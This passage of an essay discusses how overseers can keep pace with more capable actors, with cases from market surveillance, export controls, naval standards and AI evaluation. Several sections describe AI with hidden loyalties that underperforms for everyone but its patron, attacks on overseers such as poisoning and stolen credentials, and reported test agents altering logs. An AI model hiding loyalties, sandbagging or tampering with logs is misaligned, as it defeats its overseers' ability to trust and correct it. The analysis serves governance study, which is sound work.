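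In Bond and Glode's model, overseers can also be more able than those they watch. This happens when the gains from misbehaviour exceed the satisfaction of preventing it, so that the more skilled workers become enforcers. Bond and Glode suggest the police as a possible example, because criminals produce nothing except misconduct. This is only a prediction, and they give no figures on the relative skill of police and criminals. If it is right, overseers would find it easiest to recruit able people to police those who live by crime. They would find it hardest to recruit them to watch citizens whose legitimate work pays well but could also be dangerous, the group for whom a moving ceiling is mostly meant.

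Philippon and Reshef's longer history suggests a different way to keep overseers level with those they oversee. After the United States regulated finance heavily in the 1930s, skilled workers left the industry, and from about 1950 to 1980 its pay and education levels were close to those in the rest of the economy. Skilled workers returned as the industry was deregulated in the 1980s and 1990s. Philippon and Reshef think that tight rules left creative people with less to do. They did not measure the ability of regulators during the decades of tight rules, so their history does not show that supervision was good. But regulators plausibly had an easier job because the law kept banking simple. That approach is more like a fixed cap than like enhancing the overseers.

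### A market that outran its records

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and quickly recovered in what became known as the "flash crash". CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the American stock market, and its counterpart for futures markets took almost five months to publish a full account of it.

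The delay was largely due to the records available. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), investigators in those years had electronic questionnaires they could send to brokers, known as "blue sheets", separate trails for shares and options, and feeds from individual exchanges. Combining these was slow and prone to error. Some systems had no field in common that could be used to follow an order from one to the next, so even a cleverer investigator could not have matched their records.

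Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), to track every order across all the exchanges.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the database |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts a rule requiring the exchanges to design it |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves their plan |
| July 2024 | The exchanges report that the database is fully working |

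The whole process took a little over fourteen years, and market activity grew sharply in the meantime. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times as many. Options quotes grew even faster, from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. At that rate, they doubled roughly every 20 months, or more than four times between the plan's approval and its completion.

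The CAT also cost more to run than planned. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The plan implied a cost of about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget works out to about $1.60 per million at the previous year's volume. By this rough measure, the system was more than twice as efficient as planned, but it cost more than four times as much because it had so much more to record.

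The industry fought over who should pay for the consolidated audit trail (CAT). Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, won a lawsuit challenging the funding arrangement, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 scheme, mainly because the agency had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC replaced the scheme with a temporary two-year arrangement.

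The SEC also saved money by making the tool do less. Regulators used to receive a provisional history of each order by the evening of the next trading day. Under a 2025 order that the law firm Katten summarises in *Declawing The CAT* (2025), they receive only the final version, five trading days after the trade, unless they ask for an earlier one. The operator may also delete most data after five years instead of six, and options quotes after one. These and other changes cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

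Privacy concerns have also limited what the overseers can see. Critics objected to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) as a government-mandated database of people's trading, and in stages between 2020 and 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to leave out social security numbers, birth dates, names and addresses. This reduces the damage a thief could do with the data, but regulators have had to keep using older systems, including the electronic blue sheets, for some of what the CAT was supposed to provide.

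On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the database and pay its own costs from money voted by Congress. *Letting the CAT in*, a later note by the law firm Katten, says the SEC blamed much of the difficulty on having 29 owners. Accounting Today had reported in August that such a change was unlikely before late 2027. The existing reporting rules remain in force meanwhile. The proposal would keep the CAT, although *Project 2025*, a conservative programme for government to which the SEC's present chairman contributed, had called for abolishing it.

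Even so, the CAT is an example of an overseer catching up. Regulators can now trace an order across American exchanges, which they could not do in 2010, and the database has handled ten times the planned volume. CNA reports that the SEC has cited CAT data in a case about an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of clients' orders. To achieve this, regulators needed a legal right to the records, enough storage and a common format, but they did not have to become more intelligent than the traders. Much of the delay came from getting 29 organisations and their members to agree on the design and the costs.

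Another response to the flash crash took only five weeks. In June 2010 the SEC approved an automatic five-minute pause in trading for any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. The pause works whether or not anyone knows why the price is moving. It may likewise be much quicker to give digital overseers the power to stop an activity than a full understanding of it. But someone could trigger pauses deliberately to do harm, and a pause that lasts minutes for a human trader could be a very long time for a mind running a thousand times faster.

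The comparison holds best for recording what citizens do with their computing power. It is weaker for judging their intentions, because a trade is a standard event with a price and a time, whereas a plan has no standard format. The fight over privacy would also be much worse if the records described what a person was thinking. The example is discouraging on timing. If an oversight body took fourteen years to install each new instrument while citizens doubled their capability every four months, the illustrative rate used earlier, the instrument would be 42 doublings out of date when it came into use.

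### Limits that were supposed to move

Governments have sometimes written rules that account for the growing power of those they oversee. One example is the United States' limit on exports of powerful computers. In 1996, companies needed no licence to sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. After several increases, the limit reached 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, a 27-fold rise in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months.

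This moving ceiling let buyers keep upgrading while the most powerful machines stayed under control. But the government raised it mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it, and controlling machines that anyone could buy elsewhere was useless. In the formula *C* = *O*/*k*, the ceiling *C* should rise when the overseers' capability *O* does. Here it rose in response to the market, whether or not American intelligence agencies had become better at dealing with a foreign power that owned such machines. Buyers could also link several permitted computers together, so a limit on each machine did not limit their combined power. In 2006 the government replaced the performance measure used to set the limit.

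Here too, officials were intelligent enough to see what was happening, but industry wanted to sell and foreign suppliers could fill any gap. Similar pressure would act on a digital society's ceiling on intelligence. If thousands of citizens were waiting just below it, and a neighbouring society had already let its own citizens pass that level, the authority would have strong reasons to raise the ceiling before the overseers were ready.

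Britain instead based its rule on the watcher's strength. Under the Naval Defence Act of 1889, it spent £21.5 million on new warships, including ten battleships. It wanted a navy at least as strong as the next two largest combined, then those of France and Russia. This "two-power standard" allowed for the danger of rivals joining forces, as a digital society would have to allow for citizens who pool their abilities.

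Britain kept broadly to the standard for about two decades, while Germany, the United States and Japan all built modern fleets. The difficulty was economic. If, to use invented figures, the two leading rivals had expanded their navies by 5% a year while Britain's economy grew by 2%, Britain would have had to raise the navy's share of its national income by nearly 80% over twenty years to keep up. Britain instead made friends with some of its rivals and measured its navy against the most threatening one. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, set a new target of 60% more modern battleships than Germany. In a 1922 treaty, Britain accepted naval equality with the United States.

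The rule did not survive, which can be called a failure, but Britain still had more modern battleships than Germany when war began in 1914. It kept the lead it most needed by giving up the others. An oversight body short of resources might similarly defend its lead in computer security while letting citizens overtake it elsewhere.

The episode also shows how a change in technology can erase most of a measured lead. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed than its predecessors that older ships lost most of their military value. Britain had the new design first, but much of its lead had been in older ships, so rivals began the next race much closer behind. Overseers who had built their lead on one kind of enhancement could lose it in the same way when a new kind appeared.

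Navies are an imperfect comparison. Britain was a competitor with an empire to protect, and France had never agreed to be overseen. Battleships also took years to build in shipyards that spies could visit, so a rival's strength was much easier to measure than the intelligence of a mind that may be hiding it.

### Watching the AI companies

The overseers of today's AI companies come closest to the moving ceiling, because what they watch is becoming more capable. They also face most of the difficulties above at once.

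Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading AI models, sometimes before their release, but it relies on the companies' agreement and has no general legal right to inspect them. Its funding is modest by the standards of market surveillance. The British government gave its predecessor an initial £100 million in 2023, while the first budget for 2025 of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which tracks US stock and options trading, was about twice that for a single year.

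In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see failed experiments and internal versions of models, which outsiders testing a finished model can't. But these are promises, and a company that can end the arrangement at will has some influence over its evaluators. The evaluators may also be tempted by higher salaries at the company they are evaluating. If Bond and Glode are right, this temptation will be greatest for the most able evaluators and during booms.

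The law has moved more slowly than the AI companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical standards can establish that an AI agent exists and that someone authorised it to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it does. Courts answer such questions late, if at all. The paper describes a lawsuit that the State of California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The state filed its complaint four months after the alleged July attack, and no court has yet ruled on it.

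Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that would tie every AI agent to a legally responsible person, with rules that software checks as the agent acts. Like the CAT, it would give overseers a record they can follow without making them any cleverer, and it could run into the same disputes about cost and privacy. The design is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues leave open how it would be tested in practice, among other questions.

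Limits on the overseers' own capability are easiest to see in measurement. The research organisation METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, just as the leading models were reaching that level. METR could still tell that these models were very capable, but not how capable, or how far one was ahead of another.

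Intelligence is only part of the problem here too. To extend the scale, someone has to write longer tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them. Suppose a new test needed fifty tasks of about a month's work, or 160 hours, and three people had to try each one. That comes to 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of one person's working time, before any AI takes the test. Each doubling of the horizon would double those hours. Enough money and testers could keep up for a while, but if models' horizons doubled every few months, models would eventually outgrow the tasks before people could finish them.

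A moving ceiling depends on this kind of measurement. If the authority could no longer tell how capable the leading citizens were, it could not calculate the gap between them and the overseers, and the safe course would be to stop releasing upgrades until someone had built a harder test. Neither METR nor Britain's institute can order an AI company to wait, though the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market or withdraw it under the AI Act.

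## Who would decide when and how the overseers are enhanced?

Under a moving ceiling, whoever controls the overseers' growth has more power than an authority that can order a company to wait. The ceiling on citizens rises only after the overseers' capability does, so someone who can block the overseers' next upgrade can hold every citizen at the present level. The moving ceiling then becomes a fixed cap that nobody voted for. Someone who can hurry the upgrade can help friends just below the ceiling advance sooner. The choice of upgrade also affects what the overseers notice and whom they believe.

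The decision could rest with the overseers themselves, an elected legislature, rival oversight bodies, randomly chosen citizens, or the engineers who build the upgrades. An outsider could capture any of them, gaining control of their decisions through bribes, threats, persuasion or dependence.

### Who might hold the power

The overseers know best what they are failing to catch, so they should at least be able to propose upgrades. If they also approved the upgrades, they could make themselves far more capable than the job requires, and a faction could take over from inside. Suppose five of a hundred overseers try each enhancement first. A faction that chose the five could pick its own members every time, and the most capable overseers during every trial would then all belong to it.

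An elected legislature can refuse to pay for an upgrade, and voters can remove its members. But legislators might delay an upgrade that would help the overseers investigate them, or approve one that made the overseers more useful against the opposition. The citizens with the most to gain from a higher ceiling would lobby them hard. Legislatures are also slow, especially to minds that run much faster than human ones.

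Rival oversight bodies would understand each other's upgrades better than most legislators would, and would have a reason to look for faults in them. But rivalry might also lead a body to reject a good upgrade to stay ahead. Friendly bodies might approve each other's plans without much scrutiny.

Randomly chosen citizens are hard to bribe in advance, because nobody knows who will be chosen. If a rich citizen has bribed one person in ten and the state draws a panel of 25, the chance that he has bribed a majority of the panel is less than one in a million. But the chance that he has bribed at least one member is 93%, so he could easily block upgrades if every member had a veto. These figures apply only if he has to win people over one at a time, and a misleading briefing could sway all 25 at once. In a digital society, the state would also have to stop someone from making a thousand copies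 of himself and entering them all in the lottery.

*Rapid fire governance*, a chapter of Jordan Ezra Fisher's 2025 book *Liberty by Design*, favours wider use of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people debate policy and make recommendations. It claims that early assemblies have increased community engagement and can lead to better decisions with bipartisan support. Fisher expects that AI will give people the free time to serve and will handle the logistics of millions of assemblies at once. He doesn't suggest that assemblies approve upgrades for overseers. If they did, and one company's AI prepared all the briefings, that company could influence every assembly without bribing anyone.

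Even if engineers and suppliers had no vote, they would have influence because they build the upgrades. They could withhold an upgrade, or build in a weakness that only they knew about. A short story in *Liberty by Design* illustrates how few people might be needed to change how an AI behaves. A general complains that a military AI keeps refusing orders it considers unethical, and the few people with root access retrain it to obey. Their colleagues are busy with unrelated projects, so nobody is in a position to blow the whistle.

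### The regress of guardians

If someone could capture any of these approvers, they need watching too, and so do their watchers. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) traces the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because the guards were no more trustworthy. A second level of guardians would have to guard the first, a third would have to guard the second, and so on, but the supply of guardians is finite. Having each guardian watch several others reduces the number needed, but may leave them unable to watch anyone properly.

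Economic models often consider only the moves that the rules allow. Hurwicz begins his answer by adding the illegal moves, and he calls the result the "true game". The rules hold if players are worse off breaking them than keeping them. He doesn't require this to be true regardless of what everyone else does, since a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by staying honest among cheats. The chain of guardians can therefore stop once it reaches people who are better off, by their own standards, if they enforce the rules.

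Hurwicz gives several examples of how the chain of guardians watching other guardians might stop. Sometimes a device replaces a guardian, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Some guardians are what he calls "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or standing to discourage it in others. He thinks intervenors may be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

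Elections can work even without intervenors. Suppose the inspectors and their supervisors are both corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the next ones a reason to keep the inspectors honest. The inspectors also police the voters, so the chain of oversight forms a loop and needs no further level.

Ambition can have the same effect. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. Finally, Hurwicz imagines three guards in a circle, where guard 1 watches both the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2.

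Hurwicz claims only that the regress can end. Some societies can't enforce some rules, and he gives Prohibition as an example. He also assumes the hardest part, that guards behave when they are watched, and the circle doesn't work without it.

### Guardians of unequal intelligence

That assumption is much less safe when the guardians differ greatly in intelligence. In any circle of unequal guards, someone less capable has to watch the most capable one. If every watcher needed to be 1.25 times as capable as the guard he watched, the first guard in a circle of three would have to be about 1.95 times as capable as himself. So the watchers in a circle can't all be more capable than the guards they watch. A circle can work only for tasks where a watcher doesn't need to be more capable, for instance because he controls the machines or can follow a sound procedure.

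Hurwicz's other answers also weaken as the intelligence gap grows. Road spikes stop even a clever driver until he works out how to disable them. An intervenor's honesty doesn't depend on her intelligence, but she can't discourage misconduct she fails to recognise. A sting works only if its target doesn't recognise it. Voters can remove corrupt supervisors, but they need evidence, and it is doubtful that citizens could judge what far more intelligent overseers showed them.

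But those who approve upgrades have an advantage that Hurwicz's guards lack. They decide before the overseers are enhanced, so they have to restrain only the current overseers, and they can keep the gap from opening by refusing. Hurwicz's answer should therefore hold while the gap is modest and the approvers can still refuse. It is much weaker if they only start asking questions once the overseers are far ahead.

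### Three risks in a supplied upgrade

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI that surpasses human experts to seize a country. The report is about AI systems that work for companies, governments and armies, not people who enhance their minds, but the three risk factors it identifies also apply to upgrading overseers.

One risk is AI that is loyal only to an institution's leaders. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. AI workers could replace them and obey one person. A head of state could do this openly, arguing that the armed forces are supposed to obey their commander. The head of an oversight body might likewise ask for an upgrade that made members more obedient, and call it better discipline. The members might even get better at catching criminals, so performance tests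 would not reveal the problem.

Another risk is hidden loyalty, where an AI appears to serve the public while secretly working for somebody else, often an executive of the company that made it. If one generation of AI systems designs the next, it can pass the loyalty on. Overseers who help to design their own upgrades would have the same weakness, and one corrupt group could affect every later version of the body. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to hide such a loyalty in a prominent AI system, but expected automated AI research to make it much easier. Auditors might miss it if they had weaker AI than the supplier, or too little access to the system's inner workings and training data.

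The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Staged upgrades create it by design, since nobody else can match the first few recipients until their trial ends. Forethought notes that AI companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, so even under a rule that overseers are enhanced before citizens, the company supplying the enhancement would often have it first.

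The risks also reinforce one another. Secretly loyal systems could use their full ability for their patron and perform badly for everyone else. If overseers did this, the body's measured capability would fall and the citizens' ceiling would stay low, while the patron had the help of minds well above it.

The report's remedies fall into three groups: rules for the use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to equip several independent parties to resist a coup. The rules would forbid AI systems to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. To enforce them, companies would divide development among separate teams and have several people review the code. They would also record a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, so that anyone could later detect tampering. An oversight body could fingerprint each approved upgrade in the same way and compare it with the version its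 members received.

Independent auditors would search the models themselves for hidden loyalties. For a digital person, that could mean having strangers read his mind. Auditors could avoid some of the intrusion by examining the upgrade and how it was made, but they might then miss a loyalty that appeared only after the upgrade was running in a particular mind.

The most relevant remedy is to share capabilities, and Forethought would adjust the sharing to the danger. Several groups, including all the main political parties, would have access to AI that is good at strategy. Tools for breaking into computers would go first to those who secure critical systems, under close monitoring. Government bodies would jointly oversee military capabilities without spreading them widely. Employees and auditors would both have AI that can do AI research, so that nobody could create loyalties too sophisticated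 for others to find.

The people who approve an upgrade for overseers would probably need at least the tools to examine it. Each extra recipient adds a risk of a leak to a citizen who wants to exceed the ceiling, but a single recipient could become impossible to check. The report also calls for technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, so that neither has to rely on the other, or on a company, to know what a system can do.

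Forethought believes that such measures could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels, though nobody has been able to test this. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the measures, but replies that some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that several strong parties could defend the measures together.

### Upgrading the legislature too

In *Rapid fire governance*, Fisher argues that oversight should improve along with the executive's AI. He would give every member of Congress AI as strong as the executive's best, and Congress as a whole as much computing power as the executive. Automated inspectors vetted by both branches would see every input, output and chain of reasoning of the executive's AI. If they found unconstitutional behaviour, Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive's computing. Fisher would upgrade the legislature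 and judiciary first because he expects the executive to adopt AI sooner by default.

In a society with a moving ceiling, the legislature would need this kind of parity with the overseers. Equal computing power might still be too little, because a corrupt body can concentrate on one hidden plan while those checking it have to look everywhere. Inspectors who could read everything would have an easier job than investigators who had to guess where to look, but secrecy would remove that advantage. LawAI, a legal research group, describes a "double black box" in which governments put AI that is hard to understand inside national security programmes that outsiders can't see. A legislature would face much the same problem if overseers upgraded themselves in secret.

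Fisher also asks how anyone could trust the first auditing AI. He proposes a "trust relay", in which each trusted AI would help to audit the next. The relay has to begin while people still build AI themselves and can notice wrongdoing. To protect companies' secrets, auditors that found nothing wrong would delete what they had learned. But if somebody later discovered a hidden loyalty, there would be no record to show how the auditor had missed it. A sealed copy that only a court could open would be a better compromise.

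American proposals in 2026 were much more modest. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft bill from June that would authorise $100 million a year, from fiscal 2027 to 2029, for a centre in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI systems. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would study how federal agencies adopt AI and which laws burden the industry. Both branches would learn more about AI, but the executive branch would test the systems.

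The draft was later split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would make companies that train the most capable models submit to independent verification organisations. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The original draft would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, which would make rules more uniform but leave fewer independent authorities. Another House bill, described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

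After the November elections, Congress had still not settled which of its members should oversee AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions proposals for a select panel in the House and a joint committee of both chambers. It also cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a House panel to protect their own jurisdiction. Rival oversight bodies could easily have similar disputes over who approves whose enhancements. None of these proposals sets a procedure for enhancing overseers as the systems they watch improve.

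### Attacks on the overseers

An attacker may find it easier to corrupt an upgrade, or the people who approve it, than to outwit the overseers afterwards. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treat human oversight as a computer system that somebody wants to break into. They map how information moves between users, the AI, its overseers, and the overseers' software and superiors, then look for attacks at each point.

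They start from four things that an effective overseer needs, and show how an attacker could undermine each.

| What the overseer needs | An example of an attack |
|---|---|
| An understanding of the system | Poisoning the data used to train it |
| The power to intervene | Cutting the overseer's network connection |
| Control over her own actions | Threatening her, or stealing her password to act in her name |
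| The right intentions | Bribing her |

An enhancement could change all four at once, which makes it an unusually attractive target. Ditz and colleagues also list access by superiors as a way into the system, and anyone with authority over the overseers' upgrades would give an attacker another. Similarly, if overseers come to depend on AI that simplifies what they see, an attacker can target the AI instead of them.

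The paper recommends encryption, monitoring for intruders, training against bribery and coercion, safe channels for whistleblowers, and mock attacks by independent teams. It calls these a minimal set for an abstract system and does not measure how well any of them works. It also warns that AI agents might themselves steal an overseer's credentials or alter the logs.

Approvers who relied on an oversight body's own logs could approve an upgrade on the basis of a false history if those logs had been altered. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a similar case, reporting on a letter from ten members of Congress about the July attack on Hugging Face. Citing an independent review, they wrote that hundreds of OpenAI's test agents had manipulated log files and that the company remained unaware of the breach for a week. Approvers would need a separate copy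 of the oversight body's logs that the overseers and their suppliers couldn't change.

### Three bodies that approve one another's upgrades

Dividing the decision among several bodies is an obvious defence against capture. As an illustration, take three oversight bodies and suppose that in any year an outsider has a 10% chance of capturing each, independently of the others. The chance that all three fall is

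0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Even that adds up to nearly 10% over a century, and a poor choice of voting rule makes the risk much higher. If the bodies form a circle, so that A approves B's upgrades, B approves C's and C approves A's, each upgrade has only one approver. Among any two captured bodies, one approves the other's upgrades, so two are enough to pass a corrupt upgrade. At least two fall 2.8% of the time.

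If both of the other bodies must approve an upgrade, a captured body can pass a corrupt one for itself only when all three are captured, and the chance of that returns to 0.1%. But a single captured body can then block upgrades to both of its rivals, and there is a 27.1% chance that at least one body is captured. In the pursuit version, where citizens don't wait for the overseers, a veto could be as useful to an attacker as a corrupt approval.

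A shared supplier undoes most of this protection. Suppose the three bodies buy their upgrades from one company, and there is an additional 2% chance that it corrupts them all. The chance that all three are corrupted rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. Each body's own risk rises only from 10% to 11.8%, so someone who studied the bodies one at a time might see little wrong. Adding a fourth or fifth body with the same supplier wouldn't reduce the chance that all are corrupted below 2%. Using three separate suppliers, each with the same 2% chance of corrupting its customer, would reduce it to 0.16%.

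The suppliers have to be independent in practice. Forethought makes this point about military AI, where buying from several manufacturers is no protection if they all design their products with AI from one project. Oversight bodies would have to trace the tools used to develop each upgrade, and perhaps pay to keep a second or third supplier in business even if the best one were much cheaper.

Collusion can do as much damage as a shared supplier. If a captured body has a 20% chance of winning over the others, by trading approvals or sharing the bribe, all three end up captured 5.5% of the time. Honest bodies might collude too, since all three would probably like to be more intelligent and better funded, and each could approve the others' requests in return for approval of its own. To prevent this, the legislature could fix the budget and the largest permitted lead in advance, which no exchange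 of favours could then exceed. Each upgrade could then also need approval from a majority of a randomly drawn panel, whose members would have no upgrades of their own to trade.

Rapid repair would help as well. *Rapid fire governance* recommends that several independent AIs audit one another, so that the sound ones can restore one that has gone wrong. If each upgrade has a 2% chance of corrupting the body that receives it, and nobody repairs the damage, at least two of the three bodies will be corrupt after twenty upgrades about 26% of the time. If two sound bodies always repair a corrupt third before the next upgrade, the chance that a majority is ever corrupt during those twenty upgrades falls to 2.3%. But repair may mean reverting the corrupt body to an earlier version, and two bodies with enough access to do that could also do it to an honest third.

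## Could citizens hold to account overseers who outthink them?

Rival oversight bodies can check one another, but citizens also need a way to hold them to account. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which has three parts. People can find out what an institution did, make it justify its decisions to someone able to judge them, and impose consequences if it did badly. For overseers, the most serious consequence is removal.

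Suppose the overseers stop a chemist's research for ten years because they believe it would lead, forty steps later, to a weapon. A public record can show whose work they stopped, when, and how each overseer voted, and citizens can dismiss them at the next election. But if nobody else can follow the forty steps, citizens can't tell whether the overseers prevented a massacre or needlessly ruined the chemist's career.

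A capability gap therefore does most damage to citizens' ability to judge their overseers' decisions. It does less damage to their ability to find out what was decided, provided someone other than the overseers keeps the records, because reading a list of decisions takes little intelligence. But a list won't help if the harm lies in a pattern that nobody recognises. For example, overseers who wanted to influence an election could approve some citizens' upgrades slightly sooner than others', and each approval would look proper by itself.

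To remove overseers, citizens mostly need control of the overseers' machines and budget. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who intervenes needs both the understanding to see when to act and the control to do it. It warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Citizens under a moving ceiling could have the opposite problem, because they could have full power to dismiss the overseers but no idea when to use it.

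Central banks show that a moderate gap in expertise needn't matter much. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than most legislators do, but legislators have economists on their staff and can see whether inflation has met its target. Central bankers also publish minutes, testify in public and can lose their posts. Rost argues that these three checks work independently, so a bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators. If an institution is far more capable than the people watching it, he thinks all three checks weaken together, because each depends on the watchers being able to evaluate its work themselves. Removal is a partial exception, since a fixed term ends an overseer's power without anyone having to prove misuse.

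People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow because those experts get good results. Rost considers this the most promising basis for giving a superintelligent AI any authority. But overseers exist largely to prevent rare disasters, and a record of preventing them takes a long time to build. If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophe without competent overseers were 2% a year, useless overseers would still have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. Rost adds that a much more capable institution could predict how people will measure its performance and shape the measurements in advance.

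### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

If the overseers' judgement really is better, perhaps citizens shouldn't be judging them at all. Rule by those who know most is called epistocracy, and the idea is at least as old as Plato. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the argument for it into three claims:

- Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how people reached them.
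- A few people know these standards better than everyone else.
- Their knowledge justifies giving them authority, which means the moral power to require others to obey.

Estlund grants that some decisions are better than others and that some people know better, but he denies that knowing better gives them authority. He calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

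Estlund argues that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He disqualifies views that are crazy or vicious, but not views that are merely mistaken. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), he wrote that Catholics might be correct about which laws a country needs and still have no right to rule everyone else, and that the same is true of economists. He doubts that any claim that one group is politically wiser than another could pass this test.

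The most challenging case Estlund considers is John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give educated people extra votes, which Estlund had discussed in a 2003 essay, *Why Not Epistocracy?*. He grants that a good education helps people rule wisely. But educated people may also differ from others in race, class or gender, and bring biases that cancel out the benefit. A government could give the extra votes to a sample of educated people who matched the population in these respects, but the sample might still contain too many racists, or people with some harmful trait that nobody had thought to look for. Given the history of privileged groups, Estlund thinks it is reasonable to object on these grounds without proof, and that one reasonable objection is enough to defeat the proposal.

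Much depends on which objections count as reasonable, and Estlund deliberately doesn't specify this fully. Someone who thinks an objection needs evidence would find Mill's proposal much harder to dismiss.

### When the difference is large and proven

The overseers might be far more capable than other citizens and have test scores to prove it. Estlund discusses Aristotle's view that even the wisest person will usually decide better with the next wisest than alone, unless that person is so much wiser that consulting others would bring no benefit. Estlund is unsure about extreme cases. Even if an arrangement is supposed to be far better and has had a very long time to prove it, he feels that people may refuse to defer to its moral judgement, but he finds it "deeply puzzling" why.

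His reply holds up against a large gap better than this admission suggests. A surgeon who knows a thousand times as much about surgery as her patient still needs the patient's permission to operate. It is also much easier to test for a skill, such as finding flaws in software, than for wisdom about whose freedom to restrict. Hidden traits are a greater worry with enhancement than with education, because an upgrade changes a mind directly and could raise its test scores while corrupting it. Estlund assumes, for the sake of argument, that the wise would act in good faith, but nobody could safely assume that of the overseers.

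The reply is weaker on narrow technical questions. If the overseers had correctly predicted a thousand times whether a program would break out of a sealed computer, it would be unreasonable to deny that they would probably be right the next time. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey defends rule by expert institutions on such subjects, which are not political in themselves but become politically important. She says governments increasingly hand power to these institutions because the institutions outperform ordinary democratic decision-making. Estlund's argument leaves some room for this, since he isn't sure he would reject the extra power of judges and appointed officials.

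A large, proven lead is therefore a good reason for citizens to give the overseers a limited job, but it doesn't entitle them to keep it against the citizens' wishes. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy can put more competent people in charge without running into Estlund's objections. But voters then have to recognise competence. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying an expert makes sense only if it doesn't leave people with much the same problem that made them need one. A citizen who can't tell whether the chemist's research is dangerous may find it just as hard to tell which of three oversight bodies to believe.

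### Decisions the public can't follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) considers a similar problem with computer systems. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government organised around algorithms, which limit how people can take part in decisions and how well they can understand them. Some of Amazon's warehouses work similarly. An algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers understand that the aim is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the computer's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could gradually go the same way as governments adopt one useful system after another.

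He thinks people need to know more than a system's general purpose. If an algorithm selects people for tax audits, they should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though they needn't understand every detail. By this standard, telling the chemist only that her work was dangerous would be far too little.

Danaher considers several remedies. Governments could require people to review the algorithms' decisions, but the public would then depend on the few experts who could understand them. Citizens could have their own AI assistants, but most would have to trust someone else to build them. He also cites chess teams of a person and a computer, in which top players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often. The best teams succeeded by deferring to the computer, which would not help citizens understand a decision.

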